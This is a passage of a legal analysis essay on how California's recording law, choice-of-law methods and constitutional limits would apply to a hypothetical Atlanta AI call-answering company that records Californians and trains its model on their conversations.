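The first two steps are easy for the Atlanta company's 1,500 Californian conversations a month because, as in *Kearney*, California and Georgia have different laws and each has an interest in applying its own. Virginia, where the company rents servers, has even less at stake than Georgia. Georgia's interest in *Kearney* was in protecting people who had acted there in reliance on its law, and the Atlanta company has no staff in Virginia. California's law would therefore probably apply, and damages would probably be available because the company began recording long after *Kearney* was decided in 2006.

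Section 637.2 of the California Penal Code lets an injured person recover $5,000 "per violation" or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater. At $5,000 each, 1,500 conversations a month come to at most $7.5 million a month, or $90 million a year.

A year is a sensible period because courts have given people one year to sue, as the consumer lawyer Ibey (2018) explains in *California's Invasion of Privacy Act*. People who could not have known about a secret recording may be able to argue for more time.

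The total depends on several assumptions, and each of them could fail.

The most important is that every recorded conversation counts as a separate violation. The words "per violation" took effect only in January 2017, and the older text gave an injured person $5,000. In 2013 the law firm Seyfarth argued in *The Text and Legislative History of California's Invasion of Privacy Act* that a plaintiff should get $5,000 for a whole lawsuit, however many violations it involved. A trial judge took much the same view in *Flanagan v. Flanagan*. The jury had awarded a man $5,000 for each of 24 recorded conversations with his father, and the judge cut the $120,000 total to $5,000.

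Others counted each recording even under the old wording. The Daily Journal's *Eavesdropping liability* describes a bank employee who secretly taped coworkers to prepare for a lawsuit against his employer. He owed $132,000 for 44 recordings, at the $3,000 each that then applied. In 2017, according to Ibey, a federal judge in San Diego read the new wording as confirming that each recorded call had always counted separately. Since the change, the natural reading has been to count each conversation.

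Damages in a class action may still depend on the number of people rather than the number of conversations. In the summer of 2025, a San Francisco jury found that Meta had violated section 632 by collecting what women told the period-tracking app Flo. The women's lawyers asked for $5,000 per class member, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Wants to Dodge Billions in Damages in Flo App Privacy Case* (2025). If the Atlanta company's 1,500 conversations came from 1,200 people, the same approach would put damages at $6 million for the month.

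Another assumption is that every conversation was confidential, as section 632 requires. California's Supreme Court has held that a conversation is confidential if someone in it reasonably expects that nobody is listening in or recording, whatever the subject. A call to book a table could qualify under that test, but Ibey notes that judges often consider the subject anyway. People who type into a web chat may also expect the restaurant to keep what they wrote, so a court might exclude some or all of the chats.

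Section 632.7 would remove this problem for calls from mobile phones, since it covers such calls whether or not they are private. But the June 2026 ruling on internet telephony gives the company a good argument against a claim under that section, which is otherwise easier to bring. Loeb & Loeb says in *Defeating the CIPA Call-Recording Wave* (2026) that the ruling "fundamentally shifted" the position of corporate call centers, though the firm defends companies and other judges need not agree.

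The people suing must also have been in California, which is hard to prove when the company has only a phone number. In the Northern District of California's *Frasco v. Flo Health* (2025), Meta argued that no named plaintiff had shown she was in the state when she answered the app's questions. Judge James Donato pointed out that section 632, unlike section 631, does not mention where a message is sent or received. He also thought there was enough evidence for the jury, because the women had testified that they lived in California and Meta had not asked them where they were at the time. A Californian who called a restaurant while on vacation in Atlanta would have a weaker claim under *Kearney*, where the court stressed that the clients were in California when they spoke.

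Finally, reaching the maximum would require someone to bring a class action and win it for everybody. The California Penal Code does not require a plaintiff to have suffered actual damage, but federal courts require a concrete injury, and this can break up a class. Mayer Brown's *California District Court Relies on Popa v. Microsoft to Deny Class Certification* (2026) describes *Lewis v. Magnite*, in which a Los Angeles judge refused to let a CIPA case continue as a class action that July. The judge would have had to decide separately whether each person had suffered a real injury, and those inquiries would have outweighed the questions they had in common. In the Flo case, Judge Donato had kept the class together because the app had asked everyone similar intimate questions and made everyone the same promises about privacy. Restaurant calls probably vary more, since some callers read out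 card numbers and others ask when the kitchen closes.

For these reasons the $7.5 million is a ceiling, and a company would normally settle for far less, but the ceiling determines how much leverage the plaintiffs have. ConverseNow agreed in June 2026 to settle Eliza Taylor's class action, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026). Squire Patton Boggs' *Extra Large PII-zza* (2025) warns that businesses that use this kind of software, as the restaurants do, may also be liable for helping the vendor.

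Avoiding all this would take very little time. If all 1,500 conversations were phone calls and each notice took five seconds, the notices would take about two hours a month. Including the 800 Pennsylvania conversations would bring the total to a little over three hours. Giving notice on all 10,000 conversations would take less than 14 hours, and the company would no longer have to guess where anyone was calling from. A web chat would need only a line of text.

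The notice will also lead some callers to hang up or ask for a person. It has to come at the start, because callers who learn about the recording at the end have already said what they wanted to keep private. A bare "this call may be recorded" may not be enough for the Atlanta company. Taylor complained partly that she thought she was talking only to Domino's. Under section 631, a caller can object to an outsider listening in, so a safer notice would also say that another company's AI is answering the phone and what that company does with the recording.

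### When complying means retraining a model

*Kearney* was in a sense an easy case, because the company could comply by adding a five-second notice to its calls. The comparison of the two states' interests is much closer when compliance requires more than that.

Suppose the Atlanta company has trained its assistant on all the conversations it has recorded. This is realistic, since the plaintiff in *Taylor v. ConverseNow Technologies* (N.D. Cal. 2025) accused ConverseNow of much the same thing. ConverseNow's assistants worked in more than a thousand stores in 43 states.

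Section 631 forbids an eavesdropper from using what it has learned "in any manner, or for any purpose", and a court can order a company to stop violating CIPA. So a class of Californians asks the court to bar the Atlanta company from using its model until it has retrained the model without their conversations, which are difficult to remove any other way. Georgia's recording law would have allowed the company to listen in, because the restaurant had agreed. Both states have an interest, and the outcome depends on comparative impairment.

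California's interest looks much as it did in *Kearney*, and perhaps a little stronger. If companies in other states could take Californians' conversations without permission and build products with them, Californians would lose control of their words for as long as the products lasted. Developers in California would also have to get permission that competitors in Atlanta did not need.

Georgia's side looks quite different because the company could not confine the change to Californians. It could still obey both states' laws, since Georgia doesn't require anyone to train a model on phone calls. Leaving Californians' conversations out of the training data would remove 15% of the conversations. But because the same model answers everyone, the retrained model would also handle the 8,500 conversations a month with people elsewhere, and it might work less well. The company could instead run one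 model for California and another for everyone else, and pay for both.

A notice would not solve the problem either. The company can play one on future calls, but it cannot warn people who called last year. It would have to pay for the training again or stop serving California, and Georgia has a stronger interest in protecting a local company from either outcome than from having to play a short announcement.

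The company could also argue that the training took place outside California. In *Kearney*, the court emphasized that Salomon had recorded the clients' words as they spoke in California, so it could treat the recording as an act within the state. Training happens later, in a data center elsewhere, on files the company already has. A judge could answer that the training only continues an invasion of privacy that began in California, and the ban on using what an eavesdropper has learned supports that answer.

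*Bernhard* gives Californians a good reply to the objection about cost. Harrah's had to bear greater liability because it chose to seek Californian customers, and the Atlanta company similarly chose to train a single model on everybody's calls. If the difficulty of separating the data were a defense, companies would have a reason to mix it as thoroughly as possible. This would be a new form of arbitrage that doesn't require a company to move.

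Much would then depend on how far the company could rely on Georgia's law. It has had notice since *Kearney* in 2006 that it may not secretly record Californians. If it trained the model on secret recordings, it would have difficulty arguing that it reasonably expected to keep the benefit. A company that told callers about the recording but not the training would have a better case, because the court in *Kearney* did not address training and the rules on it are unsettled.

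No court seems to have applied comparative impairment to an order to retrain a model, so any prediction is a guess. The split remedy in *Kearney* suggests a compromise. A judge could order the company to stop adding Californians' conversations to its training data without their consent, and to exclude those already used from its next scheduled training run. California would get most of what it wanted, though not until that run. Georgia would avoid the worst harm, the immediate withdrawal of a working product. The compromise would be a small burden if the company retrains every month, but if it retrains every few years, Californians would have a stronger reason to ask for an immediate order.

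Some rules would be harder to reconcile. Suppose California required developers to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it, or to train it to refuse certain requests. These rules concern the model itself, so the company couldn't comply by leaving out Californians' data. It might be able to meet the refusal rule with a filter that applies only to Californians, but it can't test a model for California alone. Georgia's loss from the testing rule would depend on what the testing cost and whether it delayed the release for everyone. A court that followed *Kearney* would have to weigh that loss against the harm to Californians from an untested model, which is harder to measure than the burden of a five-second notice.

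## When the other state's law wins, and what courts outside California use instead

California's highest court sometimes applies another state's more lenient law to a Californian's claim. It applied Louisiana's law in 1978 and Oklahoma's in 2010, and its reasoning in those cases would also protect some AI companies. Courts in many other states use different methods, and a court would use one of them if someone sued the Atlanta company in its home state.

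### Three cases about crossing a border

California's law did apply in the Supreme Court of California's *Bernhard v. Harrah's Club* (1976), the case of the Nevada casino and the drunk driver. The court wrote that the casino had put itself "at the heart of California's regulatory interest" by seeking Californian customers. The ruling also required little that was new. Nevada already forbade serving anyone who was drunk, so the casino did not have to tell Californians from other guests. But Nevada's law applied in the California Court of Appeal's *Cable v. Sahara Tahoe Corp* (1979), which also involved a Nevada casino.

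The Supreme Court of California's *Offshore Rental Co. v. Continental Oil Co.* (1978) concerned a Californian business that had gone to the other state. Offshore Rental leased oil drilling equipment along the Gulf Coast. In June 1968 its vice-president, Howard Kaylor, visited Continental Oil in Louisiana, where Continental's negligence injured him. Continental compensated Kaylor. Offshore Rental then sued in California for $5 million for the loss of his services, under an old section of California's Civil Code about injuries to a servant that affect "his ability to serve his master". Louisiana did not let employers sue for this.

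The court found a true conflict because California had an interest in protecting its employers and Louisiana had an interest in shielding businesses there from excessive claims. It then considered how committed each state was to its rule. No California court had squarely allowed such a claim, and most states that had considered such claims had rejected them, as Louisiana had done recently. Offshore Rental could also have insured itself against losing a key employee, and by entering Louisiana it had accepted "the risks of the territory". The court therefore applied Louisiana law.

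The court said that it was not deciding which state had the better law, but it seemed to rank them when it called California's statute "unusual and outmoded" and Louisiana's rule "prevalent and progressive". A more generous reading is that the court was assessing how much California would lose by not applying a rule it had hardly ever used.

In *McCann v. Foster Wheeler* (2010), a Supreme Court of California case, the plaintiff had moved to California long after the events he sued over. In 1957 Terry McCann was a trainee in Oklahoma, where he watched workers insulate a boiler that Foster Wheeler, a New York company, had designed for an oil refinery. He alleged that this exposed him to asbestos. He moved to California in 1975. In 2005 he was diagnosed with mesothelioma, a disease that asbestos can cause decades after exposure, and he sued a few months later.

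His claim was in time under California law, but Oklahoma barred claims against the designers of improvements to property ten years after completion, so there it had expired long before he fell ill. The Court of Appeal applied California's law because it thought Oklahoma had little reason to protect a company from New York. The Supreme Court disagreed, reasoning that a state that limits liability to encourage business normally has as much interest in protecting outside companies that operate there as local ones, since outsiders also bring taxes, jobs and products. *Reich* and *Hurtado*, in which the court had treated damage limits as protection for local defendants, concerned private motorists.

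The court then decided that Oklahoma's interest would suffer more. A company cannot know where the people it deals with will live decades later, so it could not rely on a time limit that a plaintiff could cancel by moving. This reasoning is slightly odd on the facts, because Oklahoma passed the limit in 1978 and Foster Wheeler could not have been relying on it in 1957, but the court was concerned with whether businesses could rely on such limits in future.

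McCann argued that his case was like *Kearney* because he had become ill in California. The court answered that Salomon had recorded people while they were speaking in California, whereas Foster Wheeler had allegedly exposed McCann to asbestos in Oklahoma.

### What the cases mean for an AI company

The most important difference among these cases is where the person was when the harmful event happened. Californians who call from home are like the clients in *Kearney*, but those who call while visiting Atlanta are more like the plaintiff in *Castro v. Budget Rent-A-Car*, a 2007 decision that the court discusses in *McCann*. That plaintiff was a Californian hurt in Alabama by a rented truck, and the California court applied Alabama's law, even though California might have had to support him afterward.

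A caller who lived in Atlanta at the time of the call and later moved to Los Angeles would be in McCann's position. Some harms from AI could take years to appear, as his illness did. If the caller learned only after moving that the company had trained its model on the call, Georgia's law would probably govern the recording, just as Oklahoma's law governed McCann's exposure there. If the model then revealed the caller's address to a stranger in California, the caller could argue that this was a new wrong, committed in California.

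Whether the company seeks Californian customers matters most when the person was in California. A company that advertises its assistant to restaurants in Los Angeles resembles the casino in *Bernhard*, while one that sells only to restaurants in Georgia can rely on the question the court left open there. But the court's comments in *McCann* could help the caller. The court distinguished that case from one in which a manufacturer's product foreseeably reaches California and injures a user there. An AI service that foreseeably answers Californians' calls is similar, though the court did not have to decide such a case.

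Under *Offshore Rental*, a company can also argue that the strict state's law is archaic or isolated. That argument would not work well against CIPA, because the court in *Kearney* relied on California's continuing commitment to all-party consent. A company could call a state's new AI law isolated if no other state had one like it, but could hardly call it archaic.

*McCann* gives some support to jurisdictional arbitrage, because the court accepted that a state may use lenient laws to attract companies from elsewhere. A company doesn't have to be headquartered in that state to benefit. But this support covers only what the company does to people in that state.

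The company also has to raise the argument, because California judges generally apply California law unless a party invokes another state's law and shows that applying it would serve that state's purpose.

### Nationwide lawsuits against a California company

People outside California sometimes want its law to apply because it is stricter than their own. The Ninth Circuit's *Mazza v. American Honda Motor Co., Inc.* (2012) made that much harder to achieve in class actions. The plaintiffs had bought Acuras in Florida and Maryland, and they accused Honda of hiding the limits of the cars' automatic braking system, including that it could shut off in bad weather. Because Honda's American headquarters were in California, the plaintiffs sued under California's consumer laws on behalf of buyers in 44 jurisdictions.

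The trial judge let the class proceed, but the Ninth Circuit reversed by two votes to one. The Constitution permitted the use of California's law because Honda's headquarters, its advertising agency and a fifth of the buyers were in the state, but the judges still had to apply governmental interest analysis. Unlike California, some states required proof that the seller had known the truth, and the states also differed on damages. Each state had an interest in striking its own balance between protecting buyers and attracting business. The court held that the law of the place where each person bought or leased the car should govern that person's claim.

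Judge Dorothy Nelson dissented. She thought other states' general wish to be friendly to business did not give them an interest in this lawsuit, while California had a strong interest in deterring misconduct by its own companies. The only difference she thought might matter was that six states, including Georgia and Virginia, did not allow class actions under their consumer laws.

If the law of a company's headquarters governed all its customers' claims, a company could move to a lenient state and have that state's law apply to every customer. The majority's rule prevents this, but it makes some nationwide cases against California companies harder to bring, and Nelson was right that California has a reason to police companies based there.

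The Ninth Circuit's decision soon affected other cases. Arnold & Porter's *Differences in State Consumer Protection Laws Making Nationwide Class Certificates Less Likely* (2012) describes *Gianino v. Alacer*, decided that February, as showing how difficult it had become to apply California's consumer laws to a nationwide class. The Ninth Circuit did not forbid single-state classes, or a larger class divided into groups under different laws. It also objected to the Honda class on the separate ground that many buyers had probably never seen the advertisements.

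A Florida subscriber who sues a company like OpenAI over misleading advertising will probably have to rely on Florida law, unless the contract's choice of California law covers the claim. In a suit against the Atlanta company, lawyers representing both the Californians and the Pennsylvanians would probably need a separate group for each state.

### The place-of-injury rule in a Georgia court

Federal courts hearing claims under state law use the choice-of-law rules of the state where they sit, so the Atlanta company would face Georgia's rules in either state or federal court in Atlanta.

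Georgia still uses the traditional rule that the law of the place of the wrong governs, usually the place where the injury occurred. In *Dowis v. Mud Slingers* (2005), its Supreme Court refused to abandon the rule. The rule's main American advocate was Joseph Beale, a law professor who wrote most of the First Restatement of Conflict of Laws in the 1930s. Beale believed that a legal right arises under the law of the territory where the decisive event occurs, and that courts elsewhere only enforce it.

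*Alabama Great Southern Railroad v. Carroll* (1892), the example used in *Choice of Law as Geographic Scope Limitation* (Vázquez, 2019), shows how rigid the rule can be. A railroad worker was injured in Mississippi because another employee had been careless. An Alabama statute let workers sue their employer in this situation, but Mississippi had no such statute. The Alabama statute didn't specify where it applied. The Alabama court read it as if the legislature had limited it to injuries received in Alabama, so the worker lost.

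The rule seems at first to be bad for the Atlanta company. If a Californian's injury is the loss of privacy while speaking, it occurs in California, and a Georgia judge should apply California's law. The company wanted its cases heard in Georgia, but it could lose there under the rule that Currie attacked.

The company would have better arguments in Georgia than in San Francisco, however. It could argue that the injury happened in Virginia, where the machine made the recording, so Virginia's one-party rule applies. Georgia's courts can also refuse to apply another state's law that offends Georgia's public policy, and the company could argue that California is punishing what Georgia allows. It might add that CIPA's fixed damages are a penalty. A Georgia judge would probably be more receptive than a Californian one, but the company could not count on winning.

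### The Second Restatement's most significant relationship test

The American Law Institute replaced Beale's rules in the Second Restatement of 1971, now the most widely followed approach in the United States. For most torts, the judge applies the law of the state with the most significant relationship to the event and the parties on the particular issue. Section 145 lists four connections: where the injury occurred, where the conduct that caused it occurred, where the parties live or do business, and where any relationship between them is centered. The judge considers these in light of the principles in section 6, which include the policies of the interested states, the parties' expectations, and the need for certainty and uniform results.

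California judges must consider the purposes of the laws, not just count each state's connections to the case. In *Offshore Rental*, the trial judge chose Louisiana's law because nearly all the significant contacts were there. The California Supreme Court agreed with the result but corrected the method.

Section 152 has a separate rule for invasions of privacy, which applies the law of the state where the invasion occurred unless another state has a more significant relationship to the issue. For a secretly recorded call, the natural place of invasion is where the person was speaking. If someone in Los Angeles calls a restaurant there, the injury, the caller and the restaurant are all in California, and the company has little basis for arguing that another state's law should apply.

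A call from Los Angeles to a restaurant in Atlanta is a closer case. The restaurant, the AI company and any relationship the caller has with either of them are in Georgia. California probably still has the advantage because of the privacy rule, but section 6 gives judges considerable freedom. Courts elsewhere can see such facts differently, as the federal judges in Texas and Massachusetts did when they ruled for the people making recordings before *Kearney*.

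### The draft Third Restatement

The American Law Institute announced work on a Third Restatement in 2014. *Determining the Territorial Scope of State Law in Interstate and International Conflicts* (Buxbaum 2017) explains its two-step approach. A judge first decides the scope of each state's law, meaning whether it covers the event. If the laws that cover the event conflict, the judge then decides which has priority. Under the Second Restatement, a law's scope is mostly one factor among several.

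When nobody with authority has determined a law's scope, the draft lets courts presume that the law covers everyone and everything within the state's borders, and also events elsewhere that involve the state's residents. When a state has determined the scope of its own law, other states' courts should follow that decision. A judge in Atlanta using the draft would therefore have to accept *Kearney*'s holding that CIPA covers a call between a Californian and an office in Georgia. Georgia's law would presumably cover the call too, because the company acted there.

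The judge would then turn to the draft's subject-specific priority rules. In their 2025 article *Choice of Law as Statutory Interpretation*, Vázquez and Bogue find that these rules leave little room for the weighing of state interests that Currie favored. The outcome for the company would depend on the rules' final wording and where the judge located the injury.

The Third Restatement was still a draft when they wrote. Even a finished restatement binds a state's courts only if they adopt it, so the Atlanta company should plan for the methods courts use now.

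### Where the choice of method changes the answer

The table compares the likely result for four callers whom the Atlanta company secretly records.

| Caller | California's interest analysis | Place-of-injury rule in Georgia | Second Restatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| In Los Angeles, calling a restaurant there | California law | Probably California law | California law |
| In Los Angeles, calling a restaurant in Atlanta | Probably California law | Probably California law | Close, but California law favored |
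| From Los Angeles, calling while visiting Atlanta | Georgia law | Georgia law | Georgia law |
| Living in Atlanta, and moving to Los Angeles later | Georgia law | Georgia law | Georgia law |

The caller's location matters more than the court's choice-of-law method, though the method can matter more for the remedy. The court in *Kearney* could split the remedies between two states' laws because it considered the states' interests in each remedy separately. A judge applying the Second Restatement can also decide issue by issue. A judge using the place-of-injury rule would normally apply one state's law to both liability and damages, so a Georgia court that placed the injury in California might have awarded the damages that the California court refused.

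The same could happen if Californians asked for an order to retrain the company's model. The high cost to Georgia would be a strong argument under California's comparative impairment test but would not change where the injury occurred, so the company might prefer a California judge's method to a Georgia judge's. A judge in either state could still consider the cost when deciding whether to grant the order.

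### Criticisms of interest analysis

Critics have attacked Currie's premise that deciding how far a law reaches is ordinary interpretation. Brilmayer and Seidell (2019), in *Jurisdictional Realism*, object that most statutes don't mention cases with connections outside the state. When a judge decides such a case by attributing a purpose to the statute, it is hard to tell whether the judge is interpreting the law or inventing part of it.

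Kermit Roosevelt, the law professor in charge of drafting the Third Restatement, and Bethan Jones had defended the premise in an earlier exchange. They argued that judges decide whether a statute covers a set of facts by considering whether applying it would promote the statute's purposes, even in purely local cases. This fairly describes much legal reasoning. Judges have to interpret a statute that is silent about where it applies, and reading it as limited to local events, as the Alabama court did, also adds words that the legislature did not write.

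Vázquez and Bogue accept that choice of law is interpretation but criticize Currie's method, which asked judges to decide a question as they thought the legislature would have decided it "had it foreseen the problem". The US Supreme Court now rejects this approach for federal statutes and presumes that they apply only within the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. Most states have also moved away from Currie's way of reading statutes, yet many still use parts of it in choice of law. Vázquez and Bogue conclude that interest analysis is no more faithful to legislatures than other methods.

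Their criticism shows that interest analysis has no special legitimacy, but not that it produces worse results. It is also weaker against *Kearney* than against many other decisions, because the California court could rely on the act's statement of its purpose instead of guessing.

Interest analysis also requires a judge to identify the other state's interests. Brilmayer and Seidell argue that only a state's own authorities can say what its law is for, so a California judge has no authority to declare the purposes of Georgia's law. In *McCann*, for example, two California courts disagreed about whether an Oklahoma statute mainly protected Oklahoma companies. The California Supreme Court relied on Oklahoma decisions that explained the statute's time limit as a balance between injured people and builders, but it inferred from its own earlier cases that Oklahoma had an equal interest in protecting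 out-of-state builders.

A judge can reduce this problem by following the decisions of the other state's courts, as the draft Third Restatement requires for a law's scope. Vázquez argues that the draft's supporters must then also accept that if a state's choice-of-law rules would keep its courts from applying its law to an event, the law does not extend to that event and no other court should apply it either. But he doubts the premise, because he thinks states usually hold back out of deference to one another, and another state should be free to decline that deference and apply the law anyway.

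This dispute could have changed the result in *Kearney*. If Georgia's courts would have placed the clients' injury in California, they would have applied California law to the recorded calls, and the California court would have been protecting a Georgia interest that Georgia's courts would not have enforced. Without that interest there would have been no true conflict, and Mark Levy might have recovered damages for the calls Salomon had already taped.

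Brilmayer and Seidell's other main objection is that interest analysis is not neutral about which aims states may have. Currie's followers treat promoting each state's policies as the only legitimate aim, although a state may also value uniform results or respect for its neighbors' territory. California's courts have partly met this objection in practice. In *McCann*, the California Supreme Court gave great weight to Oklahoma's authority over events on its own soil and to businesses' need for a predictable rule. As a result, the court's method now looks less like Currie's and more like the territorial approach he wanted to replace.

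## Checking the constitutional limits on a state's reach

If a judge decides that CIPA covers the Atlanta company's Californian calls and that California's law should prevail over Georgia's, the company can still argue that the US Constitution doesn't let California apply its law that far.

Companies that relocate usually invoke two limits. The due process clause of the Fourteenth Amendment requires a real connection between a state and any dispute that its law governs. The dormant commerce clause limits state laws that discriminate against or unduly burden interstate commerce, even where Congress has not acted. Courts infer this second limit, which is not written in the Constitution, from Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states.

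### A real connection with the dispute

The due process limit is easy for a state to satisfy. In *Allstate Insurance v. Hague* (1981), a Wisconsin man died in a motorcycle accident in Wisconsin, near the Minnesota border. He had insured three cars with Allstate, each with $15,000 of coverage for accidents with uninsured drivers. After moving to Minnesota, his widow sued there because the state's law let her add the three amounts together and collect $45,000.

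The US Supreme Court allowed Minnesota to apply its own law, though three justices dissented. A state needs "a significant contact or significant aggregation of contacts" with the parties and the event, enough to give it an interest in the case. Minnesota had enough because the man had commuted to a job there, Allstate did business there, and the widow now lived there. California's choice-of-law method is stricter about a plaintiff's new residence. Its courts gave no weight to the plaintiffs' later moves to California in *Reich* and *McCann*.

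In *Phillips Petroleum v. Shutts* (1985), by contrast, the Supreme Court ruled against a state that had applied its own law. About 28,000 people with rights to gas royalties sued in Kansas over interest on late payments, and the Kansas courts applied Kansas law to all of them. Around 97% of these people, and more than 99% of the gas leases, had no apparent connection with Kansas except the lawsuit. The Court held that Kansas could hear all the claims but could not apply its own law to every one.

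*Shutts* would give the Atlanta company a constitutional defense to a nationwide class action under CIPA, in addition to the narrow reading of the statute in *DellaSala*, because neither the company nor most of the people it records are in California. The defense would not cover the 1,500 Californian conversations. In *Kearney*, the California Supreme Court briefly rejected a constitutional objection because the clients lived in California and were speaking there, and Salomon did extensive business in the state, which gave California more than enough connection with the calls.

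Due process also limits what a court can order. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama doctor sued after learning that BMW had repainted his new car before selling it to him. The jury awarded him $4,000 in compensation and $4 million in punitive damages, and Alabama's highest court cut the punitive damages to $2 million. The US Supreme Court threw out the reduced award, partly because a state may not punish a company to change its lawful conduct in other states.

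This gives the Atlanta company an argument against an order to retrain its model, because the retrained model would also serve people in other states. A judge could answer, as under *Bernhard*, that the company chose to train a single model for everyone.

### The commerce clause from beer prices to the internet

Courts are strictest with state laws that favor local businesses. In *Granholm v. Heald* (2005), the Supreme Court struck down Michigan and New York rules that let local wineries ship wine directly to customers more easily than out-of-state wineries could. California therefore could not write a stricter recording rule only for companies that have moved their call centers to Georgia. CIPA avoids this problem because it applies equally to call centers in Los Angeles.

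A law that treats everyone alike can still be invalid if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This test comes from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona so that the boxes would carry the state's name. The grower was already packing them just across the border in California and would have had to build a second plant for about $200,000. The Supreme Court decided that Arizona's interest in its reputation for good melons didn't justify that expense.

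Companies also used to rely on a broader rule from *Healy v. Beer Institute* (1989), that a state may not pass a law whose "practical effect" is to control conduct beyond its borders. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a Connecticut law requiring brewers to promise that their prices to Connecticut wholesalers were no higher than their prices in neighboring states. A brewer that wanted to cut its price in Massachusetts had to consider its Connecticut price first. Taken literally, the rule would invalidate many ordinary laws, because companies often change what they do everywhere to satisfy one large state.

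A federal judge applied this reasoning to the internet in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997). New York had made it a crime to use a computer to send minors sexual material harmful to them. Publishers could not tell whether a reader was in New York, so they would have had to follow New York's rule for readers everywhere. The judge struck down the law under the commerce clause. She also thought the internet, like the railroads, needed one national set of rules.

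Nine years later, in *Kearney*, the California court rejected the commerce clause objection about as quickly as the due process one. California's law treated local and outside companies alike and left Salomon free to record its calls with clients in other states as it pleased. If Salomon found it simpler to notify everyone, that would be a business decision, not a California requirement.

### What *National Pork Producers v. Ross* left standing

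In 2018 California's voters approved Proposition 12, which bans the in-state sale of pork from breeding pigs kept in pens too small to turn around in, or from their offspring. Californians get almost all their pork from other states, so the rule mostly affects farmers elsewhere. Two farm groups argued that California was in effect regulating pig farming nationwide.

The Supreme Court ruled against the pork producers in 2023, and all nine justices rejected the broad reading of *Healy*. Justice Neil Gorsuch explained that *Healy* and the similar price cases before it concerned states that sought an advantage for their own residents or businesses at other states' expense. Those cases did not establish a general ban on laws with effects in other states. Proposition 12 only restricted what pork could be sold in California.

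The farm groups also argued that the cost to farmers clearly exceeded any benefit to California. Four justices, including Gorsuch, thought the groups had not plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Four others thought the groups had, and would have let the case continue. Justice Amy Coney Barrett agreed that the burden was substantial but voted against the farm groups because she didn't think a judge could weigh money against Californians' moral objections to cruelty.

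After *Pork Producers*, a company can still use the dormant commerce clause against:

- a law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses, which almost always fails;
- a law like Connecticut's, which ties a company's prices in one state to its prices in others;
- a law that directly regulates transactions elsewhere that have no connection with the state, a possibility the Court set aside in a footnote because Proposition 12 did no such thing;
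- a law with a substantial burden on interstate commerce that is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, since six justices kept the *Pike* test;
- some laws that interfere with trucks, trains and other means of transport between states, which the Court treats as a separate line of cases.

The *Pike* test is more promising for AI companies than the farm groups' defeat suggests. Five justices thought the burden on farmers was substantial, and Barrett wrote that she would have let the claim continue if judges could have balanced the two sides. A company might persuade her if a state's AI law had a mainly economic purpose, since judges could then compare financial costs with financial benefits. Persuading her would be harder if the law's purpose were to prevent deaths or protect privacy.

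None of this helps the Atlanta company much with its recordings, because its only burden is a short notice. If it played the notice to everyone because it couldn't tell who was in California, it could have argued under the reasoning in *Pataki* that California was regulating Georgia. After *Pork Producers*, choosing one policy for everybody probably doesn't count against the law, whether the choice is made by this company or by a farmer who gives all his pigs more space instead of separating the ones bound for California.

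### A drug price law that reached too far

The Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and neighboring states, showed in *Association for Accessible Medicines v. Ellison* that the Constitution still limits a state's reach. In 2023 Minnesota barred generic drug makers from excessively raising prices on drugs that reached Minnesota consumers. Drug makers mostly sell to wholesalers in other states, who later ship some of the stock to Minnesota. A maker in New Jersey could therefore owe Minnesota a penalty over the price it charged a wholesaler in Ohio.

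A trade association for generic drug makers sued, and in December 2023 a federal judge blocked Minnesota from enforcing the law against the association's members for out-of-state sales. The Eighth Circuit upheld the order in 2025. The law controlled the price of the out-of-state sale itself, which goes further than influencing commerce elsewhere. Another federal appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, had struck down a similar Maryland law in 2018.

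The decision can be reconciled with *Pork Producers*, even though both states regulated only goods that ended up with their own residents. Proposition 12 applies to sales in California, and farmers adapt to it if they want that business. Minnesota applied its law to the terms of sales between parties outside Minnesota. The distinction is somewhat formal, since Minnesota might have achieved much the same result by limiting what its own residents pay at the pharmacy, which would also have put pressure on the manufacturers' prices.

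A rule against secretly recording Californians is like Proposition 12 because it covers what the company does to people in the state. California would come much closer to Minnesota's mistake if it fined the data center in Virginia for the terms on which it rented computers to the Atlanta company. Laws about how developers build models are harder to classify. A ban on selling an untested model within the state resembles Proposition 12, but penalizing a developer for training such a model elsewhere, whether or not anyone in the state ever uses it, is closer to Minnesota's drug law.

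### Whether state AI laws govern the whole country

The investment firm a16z, the libertarian Cato Institute and the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group for start-ups, have all argued that state AI laws in effect regulate the whole country. A developer usually trains and tests one model for everybody, so if a large state sets rules for that work, the developer has to follow them for customers in every other state too. If several states set different rules, only the largest companies can afford to keep track of them, and people in states that chose not to regulate AI get a product shaped by other states' legislators.

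*Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton*, a 2026 essay published by the Harvard Law Review, replies that this argument is outdated. It says *Pataki* depended on a publisher in 1997 being unable to tell New York readers from those elsewhere. Companies can now locate their users, verify identities, and switch features on and off by state. AI companies already adjust their products to different countries' privacy laws.

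The essay's main legal support is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages. The Court noted how much the internet had changed since its decisions of the late 1990s and early 2000s. The essay acknowledges that *Paxton* was about free speech, not commerce, so the case supports its argument only by analogy. The essay leaves out the other reason for the decision in *Pataki*, that the internet needs uniform rules regardless of what publishers can detect. After *Pork Producers*, though, probably few judges would accept that reason unless Congress had acted on it.

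The reply works well for rules about what a service does for a particular user, such as whether it records a call, checks the user's age or creates a certain kind of image. It works much less well for rules about training and testing, because a company cannot test a model for one state alone. The essay argues that existing state AI laws generally don't force companies to use a single design nationwide. That is easier to accept for consumer protection laws than for laws on how developers build their most capable models, such as California's SB 53. A developer could still keep its model out of the strict state, but losing a large state's customers is expensive enough to count as a burden under *Pike*.

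Shopify's ability to locate its users counted against it in *Briskin*. The same ability makes it harder for a company to avoid a state's courts and to object to the burden of the state's law. Judge Callahan feared that *Briskin* would force companies to block whole states, but the less it costs a company to do so, the weaker its commerce clause objection becomes.

### The xAI lawsuits in Colorado and California

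Elon Musk's company xAI has sued over AI laws in three states, but mostly about free speech rather than territory.

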